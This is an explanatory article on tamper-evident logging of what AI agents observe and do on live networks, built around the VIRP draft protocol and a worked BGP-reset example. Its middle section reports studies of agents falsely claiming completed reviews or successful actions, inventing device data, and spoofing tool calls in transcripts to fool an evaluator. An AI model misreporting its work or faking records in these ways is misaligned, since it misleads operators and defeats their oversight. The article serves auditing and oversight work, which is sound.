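# Cryptographic chains of custody for what AI agents observe and do on live networks

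## What a chain of custody for an agent's observations is

A cryptographic chain of custody for an AI agent's observations is a log of what network devices returned when the agent queried them. A program outside the agent's control writes the log, and cryptography makes later changes to it detectable. People who receive the agent's account of its work can then check it against the log. An AI agent here is a language model running inside software that lets it issue commands, read the results and choose the next step.

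Companies have begun to give such agents real networks to run. Kerner (2026), in *Startup doxx.net hands the network controls to AI*, reported in October that the startup had taken its "Agentic Defined Networking" live with $38 million of backing. An agent's work is harder to check than an older monitoring tool's. Howard's (2026) draft *VIRP* (Verified Infrastructure Response Protocol) gives the example of a router's processor running at 94% load. When a conventional monitoring system reports that figure, an engineer can trace it to one poll of one counter at one moment. When an agent reports it, the engineer has to trust that the agent queried the router, that the router returned that number, and that the agent read it correctly. An agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, so it is impractical for a person to review each one.

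### From command to report

*Verified Infrastructure Response Protocol (VIRP) Specification* (Howard, 2026), an earlier revision of the same draft, describes the path of a single query. The agent sends a request to a collector, which VIRP calls the O-Node (observation node). The collector is a separate program that can log in to the devices. It connects to the router, runs the command and receives the output. It adds the time, a sequence number and its own identifier, computes an authentication code over the whole package and returns the package to the agent. That package is an observation. The agent reads it, may request more, and then writes a plain-language report for the people in charge.

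An invented case shows where this can go wrong. Two routers exchange routes over a BGP session. (BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol, is how networks tell one another which addresses they can reach.) The session has failed, and an engineer asks an agent to investigate. Afterwards the log holds five entries:

1. Observation: the router lists its neighbour as Idle, meaning that no session exists.
2. Observation: the interface facing the neighbour is up.
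3. Request: reset the session. A person approved it.
4. Outcome: the reset went through.
5. Observation: the router still lists its neighbour as Idle.

The agent reports "session reset, now Established." BGP routers exchange routes only in the Established state, so the engineer considers the problem solved.

Four things can differ in a case like this. The device's true state is what the two routers are actually doing. The device's reply is the text the router printed, which can be wrong because of a software fault or because an intruder controls the router, and which can be out of date a second later. The stored record is the collector's copy of that reply. The copy is usually exact, but Howard describes a bug, since corrected, in which the software cut an over-long reply short and then authenticated the fragment as if it were complete. The agent's report is free text written by a language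 model, so it can contain anything.

Here the chain breaks between the record and the report. The first half of the agent's sentence matches entry 4, but the second half contradicts entry 5, so the engineer can conclude that the agent had no recorded basis for writing "Established". The engineer would need a fresh query to find out whether the session is up now. A BGP session can take a while to return after a reset, so the agent's sentence may have become true by the time anyone read it.

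### Custody, from access notes to shared ledgers

The term "chain of custody" comes from forensics, where it means the record of who accessed a piece of evidence, when, and for what purpose, from collection to the courtroom. Vela and Pellicer (2026) explain in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that this record is harder to keep for digital evidence because someone can copy, move or alter a file without leaving a perceptible trace. They present a hierarchy of four levels of protection, drawn from the forensic literature.

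The lowest level consists only of access notes. In the BGP case, a note might record that a certain account opened the log at 14:05. If entry 5 reads "Established" at 14:10, an investigator can use the note to identify a suspect, but not to determine whether anyone changed the entry or what it contained before.

The second level adds a hash chain. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a function computes from data of any length. SHA-256, the hash function in VIRP, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so inputs whose hashes match are almost certainly identical.

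To make a chain, the log's software puts the hash of each entry inside the next one. Write eᵢ for the content of entry i, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. Then

h₁ = H(e₁), and hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁) for every later entry.

Suppose someone changes entry 2 from "up" to "down". Its hash h₂ changes, but entry 3 still contains the old h₂, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute h₂ and every hash after it. That is easy for whoever runs the log, because hashing requires no secret. Vela and Pellicer identify this weakness at this level, since the register of hashes is a single system that its own administrator can tamper with. An outsider who had kept a copy of h₅, the newest hash or "chain head", would catch the forger, because the recomputed chain ends in a different value. If entries are missing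 from the end, recomputing the remaining hashes reveals no mismatch.

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Suppose the collector computes a tag over the reply "neighbour Idle" and gives both to the agent, which passes them on to the engineer. If the agent changes "Idle" to "Established", the tag no longer matches, and the agent cannot compute one that does without the key. An observation can therefore pass through untrusted parties and still be checked by the recipient, which is most of what cryptography adds to an ordinary log on the collector's own disk. However, checking a MAC takes the same key as making one, so an auditor who can confirm that the collector's tag is right could also have produced it. The August revision of VIRP uses "authenticated" for data that carry a MAC and reserves "signed" for something stronger.

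A digital signature uses two keys. The person who approved entry 3 signs the approval with a private key that nobody else holds. The engineer, an auditor or a court can check the signature with the matching public key, but none of them could have made it. Vela and Pellicer put signatures at their third level and see attribution as the gain. Like a hash chain, a signature can reveal that an entry changed, but it also ties the entry to one key holder, who then can't easily deny signing it.

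At the fourth level, a distributed ledger replaces or supplements the single register. If the router's owner, the neighbouring network and an auditor each held a copy of the five entries, and changes needed their agreement, the owner could not secretly rewrite entry 5. Vela and Pellicer cite reviews in which many such proposals never got past a laboratory prototype. They attribute this to high complexity and to little added benefit when the party that keeps the evidence must also prove its integrity. The first reason is easier to accept than the second, which is debatable because outsiders have most reason to doubt a party with something to prove.

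Their own system, MODEXRE, classifies recorded network traffic for forensic reports and reaches only the second level of the hierarchy. A SHA-256 chain links the hashes of each step's inputs and outputs, from loading the evidence to generating the report, but nothing is signed. They preferred to show that the whole pipeline works rather than harden one part of it. VIRP sits somewhat higher. It protects observations and log entries with MACs, which have no level of their own in the hierarchy, and uses signatures for high-risk approvals and for records shared between organisations.

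MODEXRE's chain begins when an evidence file enters the system. That would be too late for an AI agent, because the agent's account is what is in question, and a file it supplied could be false before the first hash. An agent's chain has to begin when the router replies, before the agent sees the reply.

### The origin and standing of VIRP

Nate Howard of Third Level IT began work on VIRP after an AI system invented network data. He lists three incidents from the development of the company's AI operations centre. In one, the AI produced three complete firewall policies that did not exist on any device. They had valid-looking identifiers and correct vendor syntax, and the AI labelled them "Confidence: HIGH". In another, it raised security alerts that presented traffic from addresses in 192.0.2.0/24 and 198.51.100.0/24 as active threats needing immediate action. Internet standards reserve both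 ranges for examples in documentation. In the third, it proposed changing BGP routes and based the proposal on invented evidence about OSPF, another routing protocol.

The firewall incident is the most instructive because the system already authenticated command output with a MAC. The AI wrote the policies straight into its answer without running a command, so there was no tag to check and no check failed. As Howard puts it, "The HMAC protected the channel but not the consumer." (HMAC is the kind of MAC that VIRP uses, built from a hash function.) These are one developer's accounts of his own system, and he doesn't count how many answers were sound, so they don't show how often agents misreport in general. They do show that authenticating device replies doesn't catch invented output unless a person or program also compares the report with the log.

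The March text nevertheless claimed that the protocol "makes fabrication structurally impossible". Read strictly, this is wrong, because an agent without the key can still make false statements, although it cannot fabricate an observation that passes verification. By August, Howard was making the more modest claim that VIRP records what the collector received from the device, while ordinary tooling records what the agent reported doing.

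VIRP is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts expire after six months at most unless a new revision replaces them. Revisions 01, 02 and 03 are all dated March 2026, and revision 04 followed in April. Revision 01 listed its intended status as "Experimental"; from revision 02 onward it was "Informational", a label for documents that set no standard. The drafts were about AI agents until revision 05, in May, when Howard widened the subject to operators "human or autonomous", a change he credits to Adrian Farrel's review of revision 03. Revision 06, dated 1 August 2026 and due to expire on 2 February 2027, narrows many of the security claims to match the code. It was the current version in the IETF's document database in late August, and no revision 07 has appeared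 since.

The IETF has not endorsed Howard's text. The database lists it as an individual draft with no responsible area director, the IETF official who would see it through. It also has no publication stream, the route by which a document becomes an RFC, part of the numbered series that includes internet standards. Under the draft's standard notice, readers should cite it only as "work in progress". Howard says a second party must independently implement VIRP before it can be considered as a standard.

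The existing implementation is open source, with a core written in C and a platform called IronClaw on top of it. In an undated HackerNoon essay, written when revision 01 was current, Howard called it alpha software that ran in a lab against real devices and was "not production hardened". Revision 06 corrects the essay's description of a digital signature on every observation, since the code has only MACs there.

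Howard's largest reported test used 35 emulated routers, a physical firewall and a physical switch. A full sweep of the emulated network took under three minutes and produced one authenticated observation per device for each command. The resulting chain had no gaps in its sequence numbers. Nobody tried to fabricate anything during the test, so, as Howard acknowledges, it measures speed and continuity but not how well the system catches false reports. An outside reviewer, whom the draft does not name, also ran the software on physical Cisco equipment and reported problems.

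## How often agents misreport what they did

Howard's incidents show that an agent can report things no device returned, but not how often this happens. Several research groups published counts of misreports in 2026, after comparing agents' reports with logs of the agents' actions or with the state of the system afterwards. The rates range from a few per cent to more than half, depending on the task, the model and what the researchers counted as a misreport. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents and very little from agents that run networks.

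### Work claimed but never done

Some agents claim to have read files they never opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five reviewing jobs: three code repositories, a collection of 240 mathematical proofs, and 519 documents from a software team's backlog. The eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, each ran in their maker's own command-line program, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. All the files for a job fitted into every model's context window (the text a model can hold at once), so every agent had room to read them.

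A program then checked each run's transcript, the log of the agent's tool calls (the commands it issues through its software) and their results. It counted a file as touched if any line of text found only in that file appeared in a tool result. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Another model compared the final report from each of those runs with the list of untouched files. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 reports (52.8%), didn't mention the gap in 213 (27.5%), and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the omissions as misleading, for a total of 80.4%.

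The rate of false claims is firmer evidence of misreporting than the rate that also counts silence about an incomplete review. An agent may have good reason to search a large folder rather than open every file, and not mentioning this isn't a false statement, although the prompts did ask agents to explain the scope of their review. The choice of measure also changes which model looks worse. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a full review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5. Counting silence as well raises Grok's rate to 75.6% and leaves Opus's at 59.0%.

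Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4%.

In 1,200 further runs, six of the models had to either hand part of the work to subagents (helper agents that report back to the main one) or work alone. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. The misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46.0% to 30.5% of all runs. The rate over all runs is the one that someone who receives such reports would experience.

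These rates do not apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues built the jobs to strain a thorough reviewer, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

### Success claimed after a failure

An agent can also attempt the work, fail, and report that it succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for this in recorded runs from two benchmarks whose software checks the final state of a database. In one of them, tau2-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. One agent told a customer that it had refunded $686 to their card, but the database held no record of the refund. Of 9,876 runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani classified the closing messages of the failed runs by their wording and found false claims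 of success in 616 (36%). Human readers agreed with the classification for 91.5% of a sample of 200.

The same 616 cases make up only 6.2% of all runs, because the agents usually succeeded. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. Language models that read the transcripts were poor at spotting the false claims. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

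False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. Advani treats this independent check as a hypothetical explanation for the difference. If correct, it would support the case for a chain of custody, but the evidence is too thin to establish it, since it comes from one kind of task and 15 false claims.

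In the other benchmark, AppWorld, older models such as GPT-4o write code to handle email, payments and shopping, then enter "success" or "fail" in a database. The agents entered "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had an entry. Advani excluded two agent designs that always enter "success" when they finish, since their entries carry no information.

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) call a report unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the record of the run doesn't support that conclusion. An agent that can't open a file and uses another source is therefore faithful if it says so. Three small open models gave unfaithful reports in 940 of 3,210 runs (29%), many of which involved missing files or broken tools. This percentage isn't a base rate, because Xu and colleagues added runs to balance faithful and unfaithful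 reports for training a detector.

Outside benchmarks, researchers depend on users to notice misreports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 misalignment episodes, each a breakdown that became visible because the developer objected. It classed 22.58% of these episodes, or roughly 3,640, as inaccurate self-reporting. Typically the agent said that a test or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. The count omits false reports that developers believed, because they had no reason to object to them.

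Tang and colleagues also found that misalignment became rarer per developer message between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of it. This growth is not statistically significant when editor-based and command-line sessions are analysed separately. It may partly reflect a shift towards command-line agents, where the share is higher (26.66% against 20.36%).

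Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had misrepresented its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported otherwise. People post about what annoys them, so this share measures complaints, not how often agents misreport their actions. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 regular users of agents which kinds of failure they had met. The ranking based on their answers was almost unrelated to the ranking based on Reddit posts (a correlation of 0.03). The users also rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice.

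### Misread output and inference stated as fact

Few studies test whether an agent's account of a network is true. In *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025), larger models were better at detecting faults but still struggled to locate them and identify their causes. Every scenario in the benchmark contained a real fault, so an agent that reported no fault was always wrong.

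*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) filled this gap by testing three agents on eight emulated networks that run real routing software. In 72 of the 200 scenarios, the network was healthy and the trouble ticket was mistaken. One ticket reported that a gateway kept dropping out, although the researchers had verified that it answered without losing a packet. They also rewrote the tickets in several styles, including a vague one without names or addresses. The table gives the share of runs on healthy networks in which each agent reported a fault. The last column also counts runs in which the agent used up its 20 turns without giving an answer.

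| Agent | Standard ticket, answered runs | Vague ticket, answered runs | Vague ticket, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADE (Claude Sonnet 4.6 with troubleshooting playbooks) | 24% | 34% | about 31% |
| ReAct (GPT-5) | 16% | 45% | about 41% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 11% | 74% | about 38% |

Counting all runs on vague tickets, ReAct gave the most false diagnoses. Claude Code looks by far the worst only if the half of its runs that produced no answer is excluded.

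The agents had usually disproved the ticket's complaint. They then kept probing until they found a real but harmless condition, which they named as the cause. Unlike Howard's invented firewall policies, this condition exists and appears in the device's replies. An engineer who checked the report against the log would therefore find the evidence and could still accept a wrong diagnosis.

Studies of cloud systems show in more detail how agents go wrong between the evidence and the report. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, had agents diagnose 500 faults in an application made of many small services that call one another. Two of the researchers then coded, by hand, 154 wrong diagnoses from one agent design, 50 made with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen 3.5 Plus. A single run could show several errors:

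- The agent misread what the data meant, for instance by confusing the service that makes a call with the one that receives it (86% of Sonnet's failures, 62% of Qwen's).
- It took missing data as a sign of health (30% and 44%). On a network, this would be like treating a router that returned nothing as a router with no errors.
- It stated that the fault had spread from one service to another without testing the link between them (54% and 68%).
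- It made up a cause outside the list of permitted ones (82% and 20%). This category may also catch some sensible diagnoses in the wrong vocabulary.

These figures are shares of failures, and Sonnet failed in only 10% of cases. But even when the agents named the right service, they often got part of the explanation wrong. Their maps of how the fault had spread scored only about 0.67 out of 1 against the true path in those cases.

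Other studies of cloud faults found similar results. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents diagnosing a faulty server mentioned that server in 85–90% of runs, but mostly blamed a program running on it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that inspected the relevant data and still mistook a busy loop or a deliberate delay for a shortage of resources. Models in *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) worked only from written incident reports and filled the gaps with plausible causes. One model blamed failed file uploads on a vague "backend service, API, or database" issue when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer.

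### Error and concealment

The agent in the BGP example wrote "now Established" after the router had answered "Idle". It may have misread the reply, assumed that a reset always works, or recognized the failure and reported success anyway. The log would look the same in each case. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for this reason, and Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent.

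Some misreports do look like errors. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to approve, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the model had recalled the standard argument instead of reading the one it was given. The same reports included the claim that the agent had checked the proof line by line, which is harder to attribute to misreading. In Advani's data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. That reasoning may have led the model to make the false claim, though written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an answer. A main agent can also repeat a subagent's false claim. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 sometimes relays subagents' claims without verifying them.

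The evidence that agents conceal failures is stronger when they clearly encountered the obstacle. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments by Guo and others in which agents encountered broken tools or missing files, hid the problem and reported success. Training may encourage this. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training often can't distinguish doing the work from reporting it done, but they did not test this.

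The clearest evidence comes from the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Smyth and colleagues report that the evaluator METR found that agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls, which misreading can't explain. The agents were chasing a score in an unusual setting, so the proportion is a poor guide to routine work. But they faked their transcripts, the kind of record Smyth and colleagues used to check agents' claims.

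## Recording observations and actions as they happen

A transcript is weak evidence when the agent or the software that runs it can write to the transcript. VIRP therefore moves the recording to a collector on a separate machine. In Howard's reference setup, the agent runs on a host with no network route to the routers and no passwords for them. A firewall lets that host contact only the language model's provider and the collector. The collector's host holds the device passwords and the secret keys, and accepts connections only from the agent's host. If the setup works as intended, everything the agent learns from a router comes through the collector.

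### One query from start to finish

In entry 1 of the BGP case, the router lists its neighbour as Idle. To get that reply, the agent calls a tool server on its own host, and the tool server sends a request to the collector. In March, Howard defined the request as a line of JSON, a common text format for structured data:

`{"action": "execute", "device": "R1", "command": "show ip bgp summary"}`

On a Cisco router, this command prints one line about each BGP neighbour. The collector first looks up R1 in its list of managed devices and classifies the command by risk. The command changes nothing on the router, so it can run immediately. The collector then logs in over SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote access. When the whole reply has arrived, the collector adds a header in front of it, computes an authentication tag over both, and returns the header, reply and tag to the agent's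 host.

By default, the collector waits up to 10 seconds for a connection and 30 seconds for the command to finish. It may not answer from a stored copy, so every request leads to a new login and a new run of the command. It also may not filter, reformat or summarise the reply before authenticating it. No language model takes part in any of these steps. (An optional module for the FRR routing software also sends observations without a request, whenever a BGP session changes state.)

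### What the collector authenticates

Revision 06 defines two formats for observations. The newer one, v2, starts with a header of 88 octets (eight-bit bytes). The table shows an example header for entry 1, with invented values.

| Field | Bytes | Value in entry 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | 2 |
| Channel | 1 | Observation (the other channel carries requests for changes) |
| Tier | 1 | GREEN, the lowest level of risk |
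| Reserved | 1 | Always zero |
| Node ID | 8 | The collector's number |
| Timestamp | 8 | 1788271200000000000 |
| Sequence number | 8 | 1, because this is the first observation in the session |
| Session ID | 16 | The current session's identifier, which can't be all zeros |
| Device ID | 8 | R1's permanent number |
| Command hash | 32 | The SHA-256 hash of "show ip bgp summary" |
| Payload length | 4 | 412 |

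The timestamp counts nanoseconds since the start of 1970, and this one stands for 14:00:00 UTC on 1 September 2026. The payload is the router's reply, here 412 bytes of text. The collector computes

tag = HMAC-SHA256(session key, header ‖ payload)

over the 88 + 412 = 500 bytes. The tag is 32 bytes long, whatever the length of the reply.

HMAC runs the hash function twice. If K is the key, padded with zeros to 64 bytes, m is the message, and a and b are two fixed patterns of the same length, then

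HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ b) ‖ H((K ⊕ a) ‖ m)),

where ⊕ flips each bit of K that lines up with a 1 in the pattern. Hashing the key and the message together once would be simpler but unsafe. With SHA-256, someone who had seen the tag of one message could add text to the end of that message and compute a valid tag for the longer version without knowing the key. The second hash prevents this.

The tag covers the header as well as the reply text, so it also protects the device ID and timestamp. If someone changes the device ID to pass off R1's reply as coming from a second router, R2, the tag will no longer match, even if the 412 bytes of text are unchanged. The same happens if they move the timestamp forward by ten minutes to make the reply look current.

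### A new key for each session

The session key in the formula comes from the O-Key, a long-lived secret that the collector holds. A v2 session opens with a handshake, in which a message called SESSION_BIND sets the session's identifier. The software hashes this message to produce the transcript hash, then derives the session key in two steps:

PRK = HMAC-SHA256(transcript hash, O-Key)

session key = HMAC-SHA256(PRK, generation ‖ 0x01)

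PRK, the "pseudorandom key", is an intermediate value. The generation is an eight-byte counter, and 0x01 is a single byte with the value 1. The derivation is the shortest case of HKDF, a standard method for making several keys from one secret. The first step ties the key to one handshake, so an observation from yesterday's session fails verification under today's key. Anyone who holds the O-Key and these inputs can repeat the derivation and then forge observations as well as check them.

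Howard adds several rules to keep the derivation safe. HKDF normally permits a string of zeros in place of a missing transcript hash, but a VIRP session must fail if the hash is missing, because sessions without a transcript could otherwise end up with the same key. SESSION_BIND also needs its own authentication under a key that doesn't depend on the transcript, because nobody can compute the session key until the message is complete. A verifier (any program that checks observations) must reject a generation that is no higher than the last one it accepted from that collector. Otherwise an attacker could bring back an old session.

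The software doesn't yet follow this part of the draft. It uses the generation to derive the key but doesn't include the generation in SESSION_BIND. An auditor with the O-Key and the full handshake would therefore lack one input needed to recompute the tag on entry 1.

### Replayed and outdated replies

A valid tag shows that a reply is genuine, but not that it is current. Suppose the collector recorded at 13:40 that the BGP session was still up. At 14:06, after the failed reset, an intruder on the agent's host could present that observation as the router's latest answer. The tag would match because the intruder hasn't changed the observation.

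VIRP's main defence against this is the sequence number. The verifier stores the highest number it has accepted for each combination of session and collector, and keeps it across restarts. It accepts a new observation only if its number is higher. If the 13:40 observation belongs to the current session, the verifier rejects it once it has accepted any later entry, because later entries have higher numbers. In March, Howard had recommended a much looser rule that rejected only messages more than 1,000 places behind the latest one, so a recent observation could easily have passed twice.

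Each session has its own count, so the verifier can't use the sequence number to detect an old observation from a different session it never saw. It therefore also checks the timestamp, and rejects any observation whose time differs from its own clock by more than a set limit, which is 300 seconds in the current software. At 14:06, the 13:40 observation is 26 minutes old, so the verifier rejects it.

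An unseen observation from another session would pass both checks if it were four minutes old, but a BGP session can fail in seconds. An engineer should therefore read the timestamp even when the software marks an observation as verified. The March revision made this easier by letting programs call a reply "live" or "current" for only 30 seconds, after which they had to state its age.

These checks can reject genuine observations. If the collector queries several routers at once, observation 8 can arrive before observation 7, and a strict verifier will reject observation 7. Howard acknowledges this and requires any version that allows simultaneous queries to define a more tolerant rule, but he doesn't supply one. The time limit also makes sense only for live use. An auditor who examines entry 1 a week later has to skip that test, because by then every observation fails it.

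Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has analysed the v2 format with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The analysis proves that each observation an honest verifier accepts matches exactly one that the collector produced. But it assumes that the verifier accepts each sequence number at most once per session, so it doesn't show that the stored count works. It also leaves out timestamps. The evidence for both the stored count and the timestamps is ordinary software testing.

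### A digest in place of the command

The header of entry 1 contains a hash, or digest, of the command, but the authenticated bytes don't include the command itself. A verifier therefore has to get the command from another source, put it into a canonical form (one agreed spelling, so that differences such as extra spaces don't matter), hash it and compare the result with the header. If the request record contains "show ip bgp summary", the hashes match, and the engineer knows that "Idle" was the response to that command. The draft doesn't specify the rules for the canonical form, so for now a second developer would have to copy them from the current software.

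The digest takes up only 32 bytes, however long the command is. But someone who has only the observation can confirm that R1 returned a certain text at 14:00, not which command the text was a reply to. This hardly matters when the output makes the command obvious. It matters a great deal when the reply is empty, which could mean either that no interfaces have failed or that none are working, depending on which the command was meant to list.

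A party who loses the request record may still be able to establish what the digest stands for, although Howard writes that it cannot. Network engineers use a fairly small set of common commands, so a reader could hash a few hundred of them and look for a match. Programs that use VIRP may also attach the command to an observation as an ordinary label, outside the authenticated bytes. The label needs no protection, because a false one would produce the wrong hash and anyone who checked would catch it. The information is lost only when nobody kept the text and the command was too unusual to guess. A trusted request record is still necessary to show that the agent asked what it was supposed to ask.

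In revision 05, Howard had described a more convenient record, with the command in the observation as plain text, but revision 06 drops this.

His planned remedy is to replace free-form commands with typed operations. A shared, versioned registry would list the operations that the collector can perform. Each observation would then authenticate the operation's identifier, the registry version, the parameters and the exact target. For entry 1, this might be "list BGP neighbours", version 3, IPv4, router R1. Anyone with a copy of the registry could read the record without having the original request. Howard sets four conditions for such a registry:

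- Different operations must have different encodings, so that one record can't stand for two questions.
- The same operation on the same target must always produce the same command on the device.
- Different operations must never produce the same command. If "list BGP neighbours" and "list failed BGP neighbours" both ran "show ip bgp summary", a record could describe a narrower question than the one the router answered.
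- The command that reaches the device must be the one that the collector authenticated.

The last condition depends on the collector's code as well as the registry, so careful definitions alone can't guarantee it. Coverage may be a bigger problem. Troubleshooting often calls for odd commands that nobody has thought to register. These could still be run as free-form commands with a lower level of assurance, but the records would then be least informative for the most unusual queries. Howard also mentions a smaller change, which is to include in the observation a digest of a separately authenticated request record. A reader would still need to obtain the request record, but could then trust it.

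### From request to changed device

Entry 3 records a riskier request than one for a table. On a Cisco router, the agent might request `clear ip bgp 10.0.12.2`, which drops the session with the neighbour at that address so that it can restart. VIRP calls such a request an intent. It names the target device, the class of command and a justification, and the collector must record it before the command runs. In March, Howard also required every proposed change to cite at least one observation no more than five minutes old, so the agent would have had to look at the router before changing it. Revision 06 requires a justification but no cited observation.

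A classifier then assigns the request to one of four risk tiers. The examples in the table come from Howard's March revision, and the other columns from August.

| Tier | Meaning | What it needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | Read-only | Nothing | Listing BGP neighbours or routes |
| YELLOW | Low impact, reversible within the session | A person's acknowledgement | Ping, temporary debugging |
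| RED | High impact or possibly irreversible | A signed approval | Shutting down an interface, changing BGP settings |
| BLACK | Destructive, out of scope or against policy | Always refused | Factory reset, turning off observation |

The classifier runs as a separate process that the agent can't modify, and each organisation sets its own rules. A command that matches no rule counts as RED. The March list doesn't mention clearing a BGP session, so the reset would be RED under that list. The collector also refuses requests that join several commands together, because an agent could otherwise put a reboot after a harmless "show" command.

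To approve the reset, a person uses a separate program that signs an approval record with Ed25519, a widely used digital signature scheme. (The program also supports another scheme, ECDSA P-256, and can work with a hardware token that keeps the private key out of the computer's memory.) The collector has only the matching public key, so it can check approvals but can't create them. The signature covers three things:

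- The digest of the command. If the agent substitutes `clear ip bgp *`, which resets every BGP session on the router, the digest no longer matches.
- The target device. The agent can't use an approval for R1 to reset a session on R2.
- An expiry time. An approval that nobody used today won't work next week.

The expiry time alone wouldn't stop an agent from using one approval for two resets in quick succession. The software's test suite includes attempts to reuse approvals, though Howard doesn't publish results for individual tests.

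A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved this command for this router, but not that the person understood the consequences. People can't read a command from its digest, so the approver relies on the program to display the right one. The March text warned that an AI could write a convincing but misleading case for a change, and it suggested training approvers and requiring more than one. Under the March rules, a RED change needed several operators to agree, whereas Revision 06 refers only to "an enrolled approver". For YELLOW changes, Revision 06 requires a person's acknowledgement but doesn't say that they must sign it, so the evidence of who agreed may be weaker.

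Once the collector has checked the approval, it runs the command and records the outcome in entry 4. A Cisco router normally prints nothing after this command, so "the reset went through" means only that the router accepted it without an error. VIRP therefore requires a fresh observation after every authorised action. The collector logs in again, asks for the BGP summary and authenticates the reply in the same way as entry 1, with a later timestamp and a higher sequence number. Entry 5 records this reply, which shows that the neighbour is still Idle.

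The collector is then supposed to compare the new state with the expected outcome and raise the risk tier if they differ. This is among the least developed parts of the draft. An intent doesn't have to specify an expected outcome, so it is unclear what the collector would compare the new state with. Howard also doesn't say which later requests the higher tier would affect, or how long the collector should wait before checking. If it checks one second after a reset, it will often find a session that is down but about to recover. Entry 5 is useful even without an automatic comparison, because an engineer can read it. But in the present design, the same program makes the change and checks the result, so it reports on its own success. Howard plans to split these jobs between two programs.

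### Refusals and failed queries

When the collector refuses a command, such as a factory reset or one the approver rejected, it issues an authenticated error record with the command's actual risk tier and an identifier for the request. An investigator can then see from the log that an agent tried something it wasn't allowed to do, even though nothing changed on the network.

Queries that fail for technical reasons also leave a record. If R1 doesn't respond or rejects the password, the March revision requires the collector to authenticate a description of the error and return it. Howard argues that "a signed error is better than an unsigned guess", because an AI might invent the missing data. Lu and colleagues' study of cloud diagnoses supports his concern, since agents often took missing data as a sign of health. An error record won't stop an agent from making that mistake, but it will show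 afterwards that the data was missing.

The March revision was inconsistent on this point. Elsewhere it lists four-byte error codes for a failed connection and for a timeout, which have no room for a tag. A developer could have followed either passage. Revision 06 gives error records a tag but puts them in the older v1 format, which includes less information about what is recorded.

### The older format and other gaps

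The account of entry 1 above describes VIRP with v2 turned on. The software uses v1 by default, as Howard acknowledges in a list of differences between the draft and the code. A request that doesn't specify a version gets a v1 observation, and the Python library that other programs use to talk to the collector doesn't perform the v2 handshake. Howard's draft calls v1 deprecated and forbids new implementations to use it for evidence from devices, so his software doesn't yet comply with the draft.

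A v1 observation has a timestamp, a sequence number, the collector's number, the risk tier and the reply, all protected by a tag that the collector computes directly with the O-Key. It has no session ID, device ID or command hash. For entry 1, the tag would show that a particular collector had authenticated a particular text at 14:00, but not which router the text came from or what the agent had asked. The text itself may identify the router, as a Cisco BGP summary does in its first line, but many replies don't. Someone could then relabel R1's reply as R2's, and the tag would still be valid. The v1 check also doesn't track earlier observations, so it accepts the same one any number of times.

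Refusals have the same weakness because they always use v1. The record of a refused reset identifies the request, so a reader who has that request can work out which command was refused. Without the request, the reader can tell little more than that the collector refused something at a given tier.

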